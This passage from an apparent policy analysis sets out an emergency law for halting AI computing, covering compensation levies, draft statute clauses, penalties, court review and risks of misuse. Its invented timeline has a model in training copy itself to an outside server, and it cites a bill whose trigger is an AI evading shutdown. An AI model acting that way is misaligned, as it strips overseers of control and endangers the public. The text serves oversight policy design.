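$144 million ÷ (1 million chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ $0.0033, or about 0.33 cents a chip-hour

The levy of 0.33 cents is less than 0.2% of the rental price. If the chips worked only half the time, it would have to double to 0.66 cents. Halting all one million chips for the 30 days would cost $1.44 billion and require a levy of about 3.3 cents.

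Compensation based on the rental price would be generous, because that price includes profit and the cost of electricity, which an owner saves when chips are idle. The earlier estimate for an idle Colossus 2, about $32 million a day, covers only the equipment and comes to roughly 74 cents an hour for computing power equal to one H100 chip. At that rate, the halt in the example would cost $53 million. A statute should fix the method for calculating compensation in advance, as a good oil law does for requisitioned stocks.

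An emergency might also come before the fund is full. After one year it would hold only $28.8 million, so the agency would need a state-guaranteed loan, like those oil agencies use to buy their stocks.

The strongest argument for compensating owners is that most of those under a threshold or capacity order have done nothing wrong. Owners would also have less reason to fight the order in court if they were compensated. But the money would go to some of the world's richest companies, and courts have let governments impose considerable costs on oil firms without compensation. A reasonable compromise would be to pay owners who stop because of someone else's model and pay nothing to a company whose own negligence caused the halt.

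### From trigger to verified stop

Imagine that a model in training copies itself to a rented server outside the developer's network. The timetable below is invented.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software raises an alert, and the developer calls the agency's duty officer |
| 1 | The duty officer signs run orders for the developer, its cloud provider and the company renting out the server |
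| 2 | The developer stops the run and saves the evidence, and the server company switches off the copy |
| 8 | Experts find the same security flaw at other developers, and the minister signs a threshold order |
| 9 | All five owners and the developers using their chips confirm that they have received it |
| 32 | The 24-hour deadline passes, and every large run has to be off |
| 34 | Companies send job records and electricity readings |
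| 56 | Inspectors have visited every site, and the agency certifies the stop |

The dangerous run ends after two hours, but the government has to trust the other developers until inspectors arrive. Finding the copy may be the weakest step. If the model had spread to thousands of personal computers, orders to five owners would miss most of it. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down a system confined to data centres, but don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off button for powerful systems, because they run across many computers.

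The closest real example is an American export-control order of 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone late that Friday, according to Fortune (2026). Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. This is good evidence that a large developer can cut off customers within hours, but it is little evidence about training, which the order didn't stop.

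### Eight clauses for the statute

The following draft combines parts of the American and British texts with rules inferred from oil law.

| Clause | Draft rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, including one in training or testing, poses an imminent catastrophic risk | British amendment; training and testing are inferred additions |
| Signatory | A duty officer for a run order of up to 72 hours, and the minister for any longer or wider order | Inferred; both drafts give the power to a minister or secretary |
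| Deadline | One hour for a run order, 24 for a threshold order and 48 for a capacity order | Inferred |
| Proof | Job records and meter readings within two hours of the deadline, followed by a site visit | American bill; the times are inferred |
| Penalties | The higher of $20 million a day or three times the market value of computing done in breach, with power to switch off the machines | American bill for the fixed sum, British amendment for the switch-off, oil law for the multiple |
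| Liability | No customer claims for losses that obedience made unavoidable, and compensation for owners not at fault | Mostly inferred; the British amendment lets a court order compensation |
| Court review | A hearing within seven days, while the order stays in force | American bill for keeping the order in force; the hearing date is inferred |
| Expiry | 30 days for threshold and capacity orders unless parliament extends them; a run order ends when the developer has fixed the fault | Inferred from German oil law; restart conditions from the British amendment |

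**Trigger.** A test of reasonable belief lets the minister act before anyone dies. The American bill requires a finding that an incident has occurred, such as an AI system evading a shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This requirement is harder to abuse, but the finding may come too late. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but a halt needs a report within an hour. A flexible test would also let the minister keep waiting, as governments could in the 2026 oil crisis. The statute could therefore list warning signs that require the minister to decide within six hours whether to order a halt, and to record the reasons for not acting.

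A duty officer can sign an order at any hour but is unelected. A 72-hour limit and the narrow scope of a run order reduce the risk of giving such an official this power. The American bill requires the homeland security secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before acting. This adds expertise, but any of the three offices could cause a delay.

The law could set the deadline for halting compute as a fixed number of hours, which companies can design for and rehearse, whereas "as soon as practicable" invites argument. A rigid deadline could force an unsafe shutdown, for instance of software controlling a factory, so the law could let the minister allow more time for named systems, but not for training runs.

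The American bill requires a company to confirm that it has carried out an order and then requires the government to verify this. Job records and electricity readings together are much better evidence than either alone, because job records would be easy to falsify and electricity readings could miss work that had moved to other chips. Companies will object that job records reveal trade secrets, so inspectors need a duty of secrecy, with separate penalties for breaching it.

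**Penalties.** The American maximum fine of $20 million a day is more than four times the $4.8 million a day that the 100,000 chips in the example would earn. It is too low for a site the size of the completed Colossus 2, which would lose more than that by sitting idle. A fine based on the amount of computing done would grow with the site. No fine can undo a catastrophe, which is the argument for letting officials turn off the machines themselves. But officials who don't know a site could damage equipment or cut off the wrong customers, so they should normally work with its operator.

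**Liability.** As with an oil release order, protecting companies from customers' claims removes a reason for delay but leaves customers to bear losses they didn't cause. The protection shouldn't cover a company's own carelessness, such as failing to build the fallback its contracts promised.

**Court review.** Under the American bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, so a 30-day halt might end before the court rules. An early hearing would let judges correct mistakes sooner, but they would have to weigh highly technical evidence, some of it secret, in a week.

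A run order should last until the developer has reported the incident and fixed its cause, with regular access to the court in the meantime. Without an end point, a temporary halt can become a permanent ban that no parliament voted for. But a fixed limit, such as 30 days, could expire while the danger remains, and companies could wait it out. The June order had no published conditions for restarting. Anthropic regained permission in stages and put Fable 5 back on the market worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the known way around its safeguards.

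### Relocation, misuse, error and harm to users

Companies might move their work abroad. The British government used a similar argument when it rejected an emergency power in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, via the BBC, as saying that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere." This is a strong argument against relying on a British law alone, but a much weaker one against an American law, since most of the largest known sites are in the United States.

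*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026) reports that in October the British government tabled a clause of its own that would reach AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain could fine a foreign company or exclude it from the British market, but its inspectors couldn't enter a data centre in Texas without American help. A halt law has more power over work that is still in the country. Just as Sweden can forbid oil companies to release stocks, a halt order could forbid a developer to copy the stopped model abroad. The law could also discourage companies from building elsewhere by requiring anyone who sells AI services in the country to be able to stop, wherever the chips are.

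A government could also misuse the power by punishing a company it dislikes or helping a competitor. The June order gives a concrete reason for this worry. The government hadn't published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis. Foreign governments have reason to worry too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes growing unease about the US government's control over models used around the world.

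A clear statute could make misuse easier by making an improper order look legitimate, but the American government has already shown that it can force a withdrawal without such a statute. Companies would be better protected than they were in June if the law required the government to publish its reasons within seven days, as the British amendment would, and guaranteed a prompt hearing. The government could withhold technical details that would help an attacker.

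Honest mistakes are also likely. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding and said other public models had comparable abilities. Perez compares the problem to an escalator's stop button, which can injure riders if someone presses it for no reason. A false alarm that stopped the 100,000 chips for three days would cost owners $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A compensation fund could cover that if false alarms were rare.

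Nobody has good figures on how often false alarms would happen. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. This suggests failing to stop is common, but a collection of harmful incidents will leave out most stops that turned out to be unnecessary. Regular drills would provide some evidence, because the agency could mix false warnings with realistic ones and record how officials responded.

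Users may suffer more than owners, and the compensation example leaves out their losses. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, warns that authorities who don't know which services depend on a system may have to choose between leaving it running and disabling much more than they intended. A hospital could lose its appointment software because the software runs in the same data centre as a dangerous training run. Officials should therefore stop the training run first, then close the developer's access, and cut the building's power only if both fail.

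Another protection, suggested by the American bill, is to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8. A standby law could require hospitals, power companies and similar users to keep such a fallback and test it every year. They would have to pay for a second system they might never use, and some would find that the older model can't do the work.
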